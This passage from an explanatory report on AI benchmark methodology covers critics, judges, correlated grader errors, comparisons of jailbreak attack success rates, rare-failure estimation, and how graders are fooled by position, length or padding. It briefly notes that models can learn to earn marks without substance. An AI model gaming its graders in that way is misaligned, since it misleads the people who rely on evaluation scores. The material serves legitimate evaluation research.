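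On three benchmarks, the trained model succeeded at the first attempt 47% to 74% more often than the strongest existing model. This suggests that catch rates measured on models without such training underestimate what a specialised critic could do, though a relative gain doesn't show how many false statements the model can refute.

### Unfounded objections to definitions

Lean or a contest checker can reject an invalid counterexample, but most subjects have no such checker. Philosophers, for instance, have long tested definitions by looking for counterexamples. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice means paying one's debts, and Socrates asks whether to return a borrowed weapon if its owner has gone mad and wants it back. The counterexample works only if people agree that returning the weapon would be unjust.

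In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models criticize and revise definitions of 20 concepts: ten nouns (such as "friend" and "expert") and ten verbs (such as "to lie"). Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple first definition of each. One copy of a model then described a counterexample, another copy revised the definition to handle it, and the process repeated.

Drucker, Mahowald and three graduate students in philosophy rated 60 of the counterexamples that Claude Opus 4.5 produced in the early rounds. A counterexample counted as valid if it showed that the definition included something it should exclude, or excluded something it should include. The five raters accepted 32% of the counterexamples on average. Opus 4.5, acting as judge, accepted 60%.

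Each of the 60 counterexamples had five human ratings, which gives 300 comparisons between a person and Opus. The two disagreed in 108 comparisons, and in 96 of these Opus accepted a counterexample that the person rejected. The other figures in the table can be calculated from these.

| | Opus accepted | Opus rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Person accepted** | 84 | 12 |
| **Person rejected** | 96 | 108 |

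As an adjudicator, Opus would have upheld 88% of the objections that a person accepted (84 of 96), but also 47% of those that a person rejected (96 of 204). More than half of the objections it upheld were ones that a person had rejected. A benchmark that relied on it would therefore mark down many answers that people would have let stand. Another copy of Opus had written the counterexamples, which may have made Opus more likely to accept them than if a different model had written them.

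One definition called a game "an activity done for fun". The counterexample was a professional poker player who is under stress and doesn't enjoy playing. All five people and Opus accepted it, since poker is still a game even if this player isn't having fun. They also all rejected a counterexample to a definition of "neighbour" that required close proximity. It described a farming family whose nearest neighbour lives two miles away, but two miles can be close in the countryside.

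Another counterexample to a definition of "game" described children playing make-believe with no fixed rules. Opus accepted it, arguing that psychologists, game theorists and ordinary speakers all treat make-believe as a kind of game. Four of the five people said that make-believe without rules isn't a game, and the fifth thought it plausible to call it one. The objection reads well and appeals to authority, but an adjudicator couldn't check any of it the way anyone can check a multiplication.

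The objections got worse over more rounds. In a second experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash were picked at random to attack and repair the definitions for 50 rounds. The share of counterexamples rated valid fell from 48% to 9%, while the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Opus also did the rating here. It accepts about twice as many counterexamples as people do, so Drucker and Mahowald treat its figures as upper limits.

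The share of valid objections probably fell because the prompt required a counterexample in every round. A critic with no good objection left had to make a poor one, and the next model added a clause to address it, so the later definitions read like lists of special cases. Better definitions are also harder to attack, but this is a less likely explanation because, by Opus's ratings, the definitions became only slightly more accurate over the first two rounds and then stopped improving.

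Opus did better when it played alone, but its later counterexamples were also less reliable. By its own ratings, 69% of its first counterexamples were valid, compared with 17% to 30% of those from the sixth round on. Showing the models all the earlier objections and repairs made almost no difference. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that a single critique of a solution gave most of the benefit of a longer debate. Test makers who use critics should probably stop early and, as in Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, let a critic accept an answer instead of forcing it to object.

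The share of valid counterexamples also varied by concept. Opus judged 55% of its counterexamples to definitions of "neighbour" valid but only 12% of those to definitions of "mistake", and such differences were fairly consistent when the process was rerun from the start. A low share could mean that the definition was sound or that the concept is hard to attack, so the number of successful objections can't be compared across questions without allowing for this.

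### When competent people disagree about an objection

The human raters often disagreed with one another, so their disagreement with Opus about make-believe doesn't by itself show that Opus was wrong. Cohen's κ between pairs of people ranged from 0.10 to 0.38, averaging 0.27. Between Opus and each person, it ranged from 0.23 to 0.46, averaging 0.33. By this measure, Opus was as good a rater as any of the people, even though it accepted almost twice as many counterexamples. Because κ partly adjusts for such differences in leniency, a test maker who looked only at κ could easily miss this one.

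Some of the disagreement was about what a definition meant. One definition of "accuse" was "to say someone did something wrong", and the counterexample was a mother who tells her child, "You left the milk out again." Three of the five people accepted the counterexample. A fourth thought the mother was making an accusation and that the definition covered it. The fifth found the definition ambiguous, because it could mean either saying that someone did something that is in fact wrong, or saying that what they did was wrong.

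Experts in more practical subjects also differ about what counts as an error. Two doctors independently reviewed model-written arguments about surgery for *FindTheFlaws*. Of the 1,077 sentences that at least one of them found fault with, 479 (44%) were faulted by only one. Recchia and colleagues left such sentences out of their tests, so the scores for surgery measure how well models detect errors that doctors agree on. Reviewers disagreed even about Lojban. One said that for 18 questions neither of the two answers was grammatical, and the other replied that speakers disagree about the rule in question.

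In the medical part of the collection, two clinicians answered each of 319 exam questions, with internet access and a median of 29 minutes per question. One clinician answered all of them, and nine others divided the same questions among themselves. For 97 questions, neither clinician chose the answer in the official key. The clinicians or the key may have been wrong, or British practice may differ from the American practice the exam assumes. Recchia and colleagues excluded these questions too.

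A reviewer's expectations can also shift the verdict. Halfway through, Recchia and colleagues began telling the clinicians that the model they were reviewing did badly on such questions. One clinician, who reviewed all the answers, agreed with the model 69% of the time before the warning and 58% after it, while that clinician's agreement with the official key rose from 46% to 58%. The other clinicians showed no such change. The warning seems to have improved this clinician's reviews, but the model was usually wrong. The same warning might produce false alarms if most of the answers were right.

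Reference answers often wouldn't prevent these disputes, though their supporters could cite the disputes as a reason to use them. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, the three Thai bar examiners who gave one essay 1, 7 and 8 points had the same reference answer and followed the same official grading rules. They had also written the questions and reference answers themselves.

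The essay reached the right conclusion about whether a company had to pay for goods that a director had ordered. It cited the general rule but not the exception for people who act in good faith, which is decisive according to the reference answer. Under the official rules, a right conclusion gets 0 or 1 point if the reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 if the reasoning is good. They don't specify which range applies when an answer leaves out a decisive section of the law. The strict examiner used the lower range, while the other two used the higher one.

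Two other essays on the same question had the same gap and split the examiners in the same way. These three essays account for nearly all of the disagreement in the study. The three examiners' agreement on the 15 essays they all graded was 0.36 on Krippendorff's α, which corrects for chance and also works for points on a scale. Without the three essays, it was 0.73. Three leading models that graded the same essays reached 0.77 with those three included and 0.79 without them. The sample is small, and the examiners hadn't practised grading together beforehand, which exam boards often arrange to reduce such differences.

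The models' higher agreement doesn't show that their marks were right. The study then tested 26 models as judges, and on the three disputed essays, 22 of them gave average marks in or near the range of the two lenient examiners. None consistently gave marks as low as the strict examiner's. The closest, GPT-5.4 Nano, gave two of the essays 1 and 0.5 points but the third 5.5. Test makers who choose the judge that agrees best with a panel of experts will tend to get one that marks like the majority.

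A critic could correctly object that the essay omits the good-faith exception, and a matcher would find the same gap by comparing the essay with the reference answer. Neither approach settles how much the omission should lower the grade. The three examiners and the three leading models all identified the omission and disagreed only about how heavily to penalize it.

A verdict on a contested task is easier to interpret if adjudicators first decide whether the critic's objection is true, which they will often agree on, and then vote separately on whether it is serious enough to refute the answer. The test makers can publish the votes. In *The Counterexample Game*, all five people accepted the objection about the poker player, three accepted the one about the mother and the milk, and at most one accepted the one about make-believe. The first two objections succeed if a simple majority is enough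 to refute a definition, but only the first succeeds if the vote has to be unanimous. Either rule is defensible, but the choice changes the score, so the rule should be chosen before anyone sees the answers.

Test makers who need a single mark can also write a rule that settles the disputed point. With such a rule, the Thai examiners and the models would probably agree on all 15 essays about as well as they did on the 12 undisputed ones. The mark would measure how well an essay meets that rule, so a lawyer who thinks the rule is too harsh or too lenient would have no reason to change their mind.

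## What a score means when it comes from attacks

A benchmark that relies on refutation reports the share of a model's answers that critics failed to refute. If critics found every error and adjudicators upheld only sound objections, that share would equal the model's accuracy. In practice, it also depends on how often critics catch errors and how often they object to correct answers.

Let p be the share of answers that are wrong before anyone attacks them, s the catch rate and f the false alarm rate. Wrong answers that survive make up p(1 − s) of all answers, and right answers that survive make up (1 − p)(1 − f). The chance that a surviving answer is wrong is therefore

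P(wrong | survives) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

The table applies this to a model that is wrong 30% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Catch rate | Answers that survive | Survivors that are wrong | Refuted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 4% | 89% |
| 60% | 79% | 15% | 84% |
| 9% | 94% | 29% | 44% |

The best model in REFUTE caught about 9% of the wrong programs. Against such a critic, a model that is right 70% of the time scores 94%, and an answer that survives is almost as likely to be wrong as one that nobody has attacked. More than half of the refuted answers are right, because the critic's false alarms outnumber the few real errors it finds.

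Better adjudication solves only part of this problem. If the adjudicator never upheld an unfounded objection, every refuted answer would be wrong, but with a catch rate of 9%, 28% of the surviving answers would still be wrong. A critic whose catch rate equals its false alarm rate is an extreme case of Popper's weak test, because its attacks leave the chance of error at exactly p.

### A conjecture that survived for decades

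A claim can go unrefuted for a long time because counterexamples are hard to find. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that use polynomials to turn n complex numbers into n others. The Jacobian determinant of such a map describes, roughly, how much it stretches space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, one can undo the map near any point. According to the conjecture, one can then undo the whole map with polynomials.

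For decades, mathematicians could neither prove the conjecture nor find a counterexample. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced on social media that he had found a counterexample with the company's model Fable (Monash Lens, *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*). The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) writes out the map in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. The map acts on three complex numbers, and its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). It has no inverse because these three points have the same result.

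Checking the counterexample takes a short calculation. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed it with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, and other people published checks in Lean on the day of the announcement. Finding the map was much harder. Tao points out that about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant have to vanish, while a general polynomial of the map's degree, seven, has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He therefore considers it highly unlikely that a brute-force search would have found the map.

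The decades of failed attempts were therefore weaker evidence for the conjecture than one would expect from their number, because most had little chance of finding this counterexample. The conjecture is still open for maps of two complex numbers.

### Critics with the same blind spots

Using more critics raises the catch rate only if they miss different errors. Suppose five critics each catch 60% of wrong answers. If their misses are independent, all five miss only 0.4⁵, or about 1%, of the errors. Now suppose that none of the five can detect a fifth of the errors, and that each catches 75% of the rest. Each critic still catches 60% alone, but together they miss about 20%, and adding a hundred more critics with the same limitation would not reduce that below 20%.

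Adding critics also increases false alarms. If each critic independently rejects 5% of correct answers, and one upheld objection is enough to fail an answer, five critics reject 23% of correct answers. For the model that is wrong 30% of the time, 15% of the answers that survive one critic are wrong. Five critics would reduce that share to 0.6% if their misses were independent, but only to 10% if they had the shared blind spot.

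Omissions in answers to many-answer tasks could be such a blind spot, since Fox and colleagues found that most judges barely noticed when a medical note lacked a fact. Studies also show that judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three judges with Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. On HealthBench, a set of chatbot replies to medical questions, Jev made 92 errors when deciding whether a reply met a criterion. The three judges repeated its error in 55.8% of their verdicts on these items. If they had erred independently of Jev, they would have been expected to do so in 27.5%, based on how often each judge gave the same wrong verdict on comparable items.

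The overlap was even larger where Jev was most confident. On 84 confident errors from seven other sets of texts, the judges repeated Jev's verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with an expected 50.3%. Human raters had disagreed about most of these items, so some of the "errors" are debatable. That doesn't explain the overlap on HealthBench, where the physicians had agreed unanimously on 11 of the 12 confident errors in the sample. The three judges still repeated Jev's verdict 32 times out of 36, compared with an expected 10. The median of the three judges' verdicts never did significantly better than the best single judge.

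*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures the effect of such overlap. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and a model's answer counted as wrong if it differed from the most common label. The models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the items. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have led to fewer than one.

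If k judges have an average correlation of r between their errors, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.2. However many judges one adds, the number can't exceed 1/r, or 2.6.

The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that a majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if they were independent. Some of the shared errors may come from ambiguous items, where a judge can be marked wrong for siding with a reasonable minority.

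A panel of judges can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels in online shops, reports that 21 judge configurations were worth only about 2.6 independent votes but together outperformed every individual judge. Judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Pooling probably helps most when the judges are about equally good, because otherwise the weaker ones can outvote the best.

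Shared errors also affect adjudication. In Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, a unanimous vote by the judges is final, and people review only the claims on which the judges disagree, so they never see an error that all the judges share. People could estimate how often this happens by reviewing a random sample of the unanimous verdicts.

### Sampling and searching

Random testing can put an upper limit on a model's failure rate even when it finds no failures. If a model's failure rate is r, the chance that it passes 300 random trials is (1 − r)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when r is 1%. After 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. The limit after n such trials is about 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials. If the grader detects only half of all failures, each limit doubles.

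A search that finds a failure shows that a model can fail, but not how often. Suppose attempts are random draws and the model fails on one in 1,000. A search with 10 attempts has a 1% chance of finding a failure, and one with 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance. Two testers could report attack success rates of 1% and 63% for the same model, and both would be correct. In practice, a good search uses the results of earlier attempts to choose later ones, so knowing the number of attempts isn't enough to calculate the failure rate.

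Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that searches can mislead by finding failures too rare ever to occur in practice, or by missing common ones because they look at the wrong kind of input or get stuck.

The failure rate in ordinary use matters most for accidental errors. For misuse, one input that reliably produces instructions for a weapon matters even if no ordinary user would type it, because attackers can share it.

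### Comparing attack success rates

Developers often compare models by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which attackers got a model to comply. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many of these comparisons are meaningless. They say two rates are comparable only if the quantities they estimate make sense to compare, and if the requests and the judge measure those quantities accurately.

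One of their examples is a published comparison of two attacks on the model Llama 2 13B. One attack varied the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words, and had a success rate of 89%. The other added a string of characters to the request, and had a success rate of 31%. But the first attack got 392 replies to each request and counted as a success if the most promising one was harmful, while the second got only one reply. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts.

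The number of attempts can change which model looks safer. Suppose model A complies with every harmful request 20% of the time, while model B always complies with the same fifth of the requests and never with the rest. With one attempt per request, attacks succeed on about 20% of requests for both models. With 49 attempts per request, they succeed on almost 100% for A and still 20% for B.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect in Llama 2. Making its replies more random hardly changed the success rate for single attempts, which stayed near 20% except at the most extreme settings. But it greatly raised the share of requests that worked at least once in 49 attempts, because more requests had a small chance of working. In another experiment, they sent 160 requests to the 7B version 50 times each with no special attack, and 83% worked at least once. In an earlier study, the best of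 17 attacks had reached 88% on the same model with a similar number of attempts, though the two studies used different judges.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) sent each of 313 harmful requests to five models 10,000 times. Llama-3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave a single reply made of its most probable words, but it complied with 74.0% at least once in 10,000 attempts. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%. Llama-3.1 8B looked safer than Qwen2.5 7B after a few attempts per request, but less safe after 1,000.

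Such large numbers of attempts also magnify the effect of the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly calls one in 10,000 harmless replies harmful, it has a 63% chance of making this mistake at least once in 10,000 harmless replies to the same request. A model that never complied would then appear to have complied with most of the requests.

Even with one attempt per request, the judge can create a difference between two equally safe models. If attacks on a model really succeed at a rate of α, the judge will report

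sα + f(1 − α)

on average, where s is the share of harmful replies that it flags and f the share of harmless ones. Suppose α is 50% for two models. If the judge has s = 0.90 and f = 0.30 on one model's replies, it reports 60%. If it has s = 0.76 and f = 0.16 on the other's, it reports 46%. The judge is right about 80% of the replies from each model, so a check of its overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

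The requests used in an attack may not be harmful. One published set of supposedly forbidden requests includes "What are some tips for successfully using adult dating apps?" Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the set's ten requests about political activities and judged that complying with one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about a model's safety. For contested categories such as hate speech, a judge's accuracy is undefined until someone states what counts as a violation.

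Chouldechova and colleagues don't object to attacks meant to discover failures, since a single example can be valuable without a success rate. It is also reasonable to measure success after many attempts, because real attackers can try again. These rates can be compared across models if testers use the same requests and the same number of attempts for every model, and check the judge separately on each model's replies. Reporting success after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts would also show whether the ranking changes with the number of attempts.

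Using the same attack on every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Attackers may have developed it on one of the models, and it may work less well on the others. The comparison then shows which model resists that attack best, but another attack might rank the models differently.

### Tests built against one model

Choosing questions that one model gets wrong puts that model at a disadvantage. Suppose models A and B each answer 80% of a large set of questions correctly, with independent errors. If the testers keep only the questions that A got wrong, A scores 0% on the new test and B scores 80%, though the two models were equally accurate on the full set.

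Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this effect with 18 models. They used a program that trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of the questions and removes the questions that most of the classifiers get right. They ran it on four datasets, once with each of the 18 models, and then tested all the models on the remaining questions.

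The questions left after filtering were harder for nearly every model. On one dataset, most models had scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45% on the remaining questions, where guessing gives about 33%. Filtering most disadvantaged the model used as the filter. All but the weakest models dropped several places in the ranking when used as the filter, and none rose. The ranking of the other models also changed considerably with the choice of filter.

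Tests that people write against a live model show the same bias. Annotators wrote the questions in the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI to fool RoBERTa-Large. Most models in Phang and colleagues' comparison scored about as well as guessing on these questions, but RoBERTa-Large scored clearly worse than guessing. In Song and colleagues' more recent search of Wikipedia, the model probed to find a set of questions, whether GPT-4o or Llama-3.3 70B, did worse on that set than the other model did.

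Filtering was also more likely to keep questions that human annotators had disagreed on. Some of these are hard, some ambiguous and some mislabelled, and Phang and colleagues couldn't tell how many were of each type. Filtering can therefore turn a test of single-answer questions into one made up largely of contested questions, which are still scored as if each had one right answer.

Supporters of such tests can fairly reply that the tests are harder for almost everyone, which is useful when ordinary scores are near the maximum. On two of the four datasets, stronger models still tended to rank higher after filtering. When all the scores are close to guessing, a few questions can change a model's rank, so some reshuffling is expected. Questions that people disagree on can also be informative if the test asks models to predict the spread of human answers.

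Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not judging a test's difficulty by the model used to build it. Filtering with several models at once would spread the disadvantage among them, but it wouldn't reduce the share of disputed questions and would still favour models left out of the filtering. The five models that helped select the questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* are therefore at a disadvantage against newer ones.

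### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Some methods try to estimate rare failure rates without waiting for the failures to happen. Each request has its own probability of producing a harmful reply, which may be tiny but isn't zero. Jones and colleagues measure this probability for a few hundred or a thousand randomly generated requests, and use the ten highest values to predict the maximum among many more requests.

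The prediction uses a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. If q is the highest probability to expect among n requests, then for many distributions −log(−log q) rises roughly in a straight line as log n increases. Suppose the highest probability is 0.1% among 100 requests and 1% among 1,000. Then −log₁₀ q has fallen from 3 to 2, a factor of two thirds. Each further tenfold increase in requests should reduce it by the same factor, which gives these forecasts:

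| Requests | Highest probability of a harmful reply |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 12.9% (forecast) |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the maximum among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings for this task, the method underestimated the maximum in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did so in 72%. Underestimating is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is.

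Even with a margin as wide as a factor of ten, a developer may be able to tell whether to expect a failure in the first week or the first decade. However, most of the forecasts were for the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is easy to compute, rather than the probability of any harmful reply. The method also assumes that future requests will resemble the ones tested, which is not true when attackers adapt to the model.

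Angell and colleagues instead estimate how often a model gives a harmful reply to one particular request. They alter the model's internal activity so that it produces harmful replies more often, sample replies from the altered model, and correct for the alteration. The estimate from k replies is

(1/k) Σ hᵢ × P(replyᵢ in the original model) / P(replyᵢ in the altered model),

where hᵢ is 1 if reply i is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose a harmful reply has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the original model and 1 in 10 in the altered one. Among 500 replies from the altered model, about 50 will be harmful, and each counts as one thousandth of a failure. The estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 replies from the original model, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing the failure at all.

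This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. But innocent-looking rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording doesn't apply to others. Outsiders usually can't use the method on commercial models because it requires access to the model's internal activity.

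Importance sampling can give very inaccurate estimates if the altered model fails in different ways from the original, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. Suppose the original model has two equally common types of failure and the altered model almost never produces one of them. Most estimates will then be half the true rate, and the occasional sample that includes the missing type will give an estimate that is far too high. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead sample many partial replies from the unaltered model and repeatedly shift their effort to those whose internal signals suggest that a failure is coming.

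For the rarest outputs, methods that search for inputs leading to a particular output often find none and return an estimate of exactly zero, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). That zero means only that the search found nothing, so it would be a mistake to report it as the model's failure rate.

### Correcting scores based on an answer key

Scores from an answer key need correcting for the grader's errors too. If a is the model's true accuracy, Lee and colleagues' expression for the share of answers that a grader passes becomes

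observed score = (1 − s) + a(s − f).

The same formula gives the share of answers that a critic does not reject. If a model's true accuracy is 60%, a matcher that catches half of its wrong answers and rejects 5% of its right ones would give it a score of 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.45, or 77%. Good matchers catch a much larger share of wrong answers, so their scores usually need less correction than critics' scores do.

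*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) gives a measured example. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged short science answers against lists of ten required points. Zhu built the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. The judge accepted 10.4% of the missing points and rejected 0.1% of those present, so s was 0.896 and f was 0.001. The answers contained 5.45 of the ten points on average. The formula predicts an average score of 5.92, about 0.47 too high, and the judge's actual average was 0.46 too high.

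Zhu also shows that a common statistic from exam design can't replace the sample of graded answers that the correction requires. The statistic measures how consistently the points on a checklist separate good answers from bad. It was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for perfect ones. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality.

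Testers who only want to rank models may not need known verdicts. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a judge marks answers right or wrong and has the same error rates for every model, its scores rank the models correctly, given enough questions. This follows from the formula, because the observed score rises with a whenever s is greater than f. The true accuracies remain unknown, because many combinations of a, s and f give the same score.

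This guarantee fails when a judge can give three or more different marks, as in many rubrics. The judge might be generous to poor answers and strict with middling ones, or the reverse, so the same set of marks can fit different rankings. Even unlimited data wouldn't show which ranking is correct without further assumptions about the judge.

The assumption of equal error rates can also fail, as it did for the judges that misread Claude 2.1. Testers can check this assumption by having people grade a sample of each model's answers. On contested tasks, different groups of people would give different values of s and f, so the correction can only show how a model would have scored by one group's standard.

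## How graders and critics are fooled

Correcting a score for a grader's known error rates works only if those rates stay the same. They may change once developers know what the grader rewards, because a model can learn to produce the features that earn marks even when its answers lack substance.

A grader that relies on such features can look skilled on ordinary answers. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) examines judges that compare two answers about a picture. In the original data, the more informative answer was better in 68% of pairs, so a judge could be right 68% of the time by always choosing it, without looking at the picture. The judges tested scored above 65%. When the researchers rebalanced the data so that the more informative answer was better in only half of the pairs, the judges' accuracy fell to slightly above guessing.

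### Agreement with people and resistance to attack

Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, measured both properties for programs that score replies in a conversation. They used 100 casual conversations from the DailyDialog dataset and 60 from Topical-Chat, whose speakers draw on supplied facts. For each conversation, they took a reply written by a person and made about 20 bad alternatives of four kinds: the same reply with a speaker label in front, a stock phrase, a scrambled or ungrammatical version, and a repetition of something already in the conversation. A bad alternative counted as a successful attack if the program failed to score the human reply higher.

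The table gives results for DailyDialog. Kendall's τ measures how well a metric's ranking of replies agrees with human ratings, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. UniEval is a small model trained to score dialogue, and the other metrics are prompts to general-purpose models.

| Metric | Agreement with people (τ) | Attacks that succeed, average of four kinds | Speaker label | Repetition |
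|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval | 0.35 | 23% | 7% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5, single score | 0.51 | 17% | 11% | 48% |
| GPT-3.5, weighted score | 0.49 | 12% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-4o, single score | 0.56 | 10% | 27% | 6% |
| GPT-4o, weighted score | 0.53 | 3% | 3% | 5% |

A weighted score averages the marks from 1 to 5, weighting each by the probability the model gives it. If GPT-4o gives 4 a probability of 70% and 5 a probability of 30%, the single score is 4 and the weighted score is 4.3. Agreement alone would favor GPT-4o's single score, but speaker labels fooled it nine times as often as the weighted score. Vasselli and colleagues attribute this to frequent ties. A tie between a reply and the same reply with a label isn't absurd, so part of the 27% reflects a coarse scale rather than a preference for labels.

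On Topical-Chat, UniEval and GPT-3.5's single score agreed with people about equally well (0.49 and 0.47), but attacks succeeded 1% of the time against UniEval and 14% against GPT-3.5. Repetition attacks on UniEval succeeded 4% of the time, down from 76%. Vasselli and colleagues suggest that longer replies make repetition easier to spot. UniEval's training on artificial data based on Topical-Chat may also have helped.

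Among the nine metrics tested on DailyDialog, those that agreed more with human ratings also tended to resist attacks better. The correlation between τ and the average attack success rate is about −0.56, and the two GPT-4o metrics had the highest agreement and the lowest attack success rates. But the correlation is far from perfect, so a metric could agree well with human ratings and still be fooled by a simple trick.

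### Control answers

Testers can look for such weaknesses by grading control answers whose correct scores they know in advance. An empty reply, a stock phrase, a restatement of the question and a good answer to a different question should all score close to zero, and the reference answer should get full marks.

Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBAM*, ran three controls on their benchmark of 81 German public-law exam cases. Three judges compare each essay with a reference solution, which averages 7,080 words, and the essay receives the median of their marks. The reference solution scored 100 in every case when submitted as an essay, and a copy of the case facts scored 0. The solution to a different case also scored 0, although it was expert legal prose full of citations. A panel that rewarded legal style would have given that solution some credit.

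Zubaer and colleagues point out that this is the easy case, because judges with the reference answer can spot a solution to another problem without any legal judgement. The controls also test only the ends of the scale, while the 32 models in the study averaged between 4.8 and 76.4. The three judges' averages for the best model, Claude Opus 5, were 70, 90 and 74. Fox and colleagues used a harder control, medical notes with one fact removed, and most ordinary judges failed it.

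Another control is to compare an answer with an exact copy of itself, since the only right verdict is a tie. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), the judge Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie in all 40 comparisons of identical written answers. But it named a winner in all 40 comparisons of two empty answers and all 40 of two answers containing only blank space. Pooling the three sets gives a false preference rate of 67%, although the rate in each set was either 0% or 100%. Each set of blank comparisons also repeated a single prompt with the judge's randomness set to zero, so it is closer to one observation than to 40. Still, the judge plainly failed to handle blank answers sensibly, and a simple program could remove them first.

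### Order, length, tone and family

Judges that compare two answers may favour one because of its position. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the answers and counted the verdicts that changed, then subtracted the number that changed when they sent the same prompt again. This left 37 and 21 changed verdicts in 100 for two judges from 2024, at most 6 for five judges from 2026, and up to 24 for decision models, which are classifiers like Jev.

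Not every recent judge has improved this much. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. The last two were among the judges that gave nearly identical verdicts when asked again. In *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, Lagonsin (2026) describes Google's advice on auditing judges. It begins with repeated runs, but these can't expose a bias that is the same every time. Google also advises comparing judges with human experts, with a correction for chance agreement, and using several judges.

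In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used four older families of open models as judges and found that swapping the order of the two answers reversed 55.4% of verdicts. Choosing at random would reverse 50%, so position must have driven many of these verdicts. Asking in both orders and counting a reversal as a tie cancels the bias, but with judges like these it also turns more than half of the comparisons into ties and discards any information about quality in those verdicts.

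Longer answers now do better with some graders and worse with others. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but all five judges tested by Lukassen and colleagues in 2026 were more likely to reject a good answer when it was padded with redundant phrases. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their judges (at most about 0.01), but a correlation over ordinary answers can miss a reaction to deliberate padding. Reward models, which score answers during training, can also be biased for or against length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested how often they picked the correct answer to a mathematics problem over a wrong one. Skywork-Qwen-8B did so 84.9% of the time when the correct answer was concise and 71.0% when it was wordy. DeBERTa, an older reward model, did so 49.5% of the time when the correct answer was concise and 83.7% when it was wordy. After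 a correction for length, DeBERTa scored about 46% on both, so its higher score on wordy answers came from their length.

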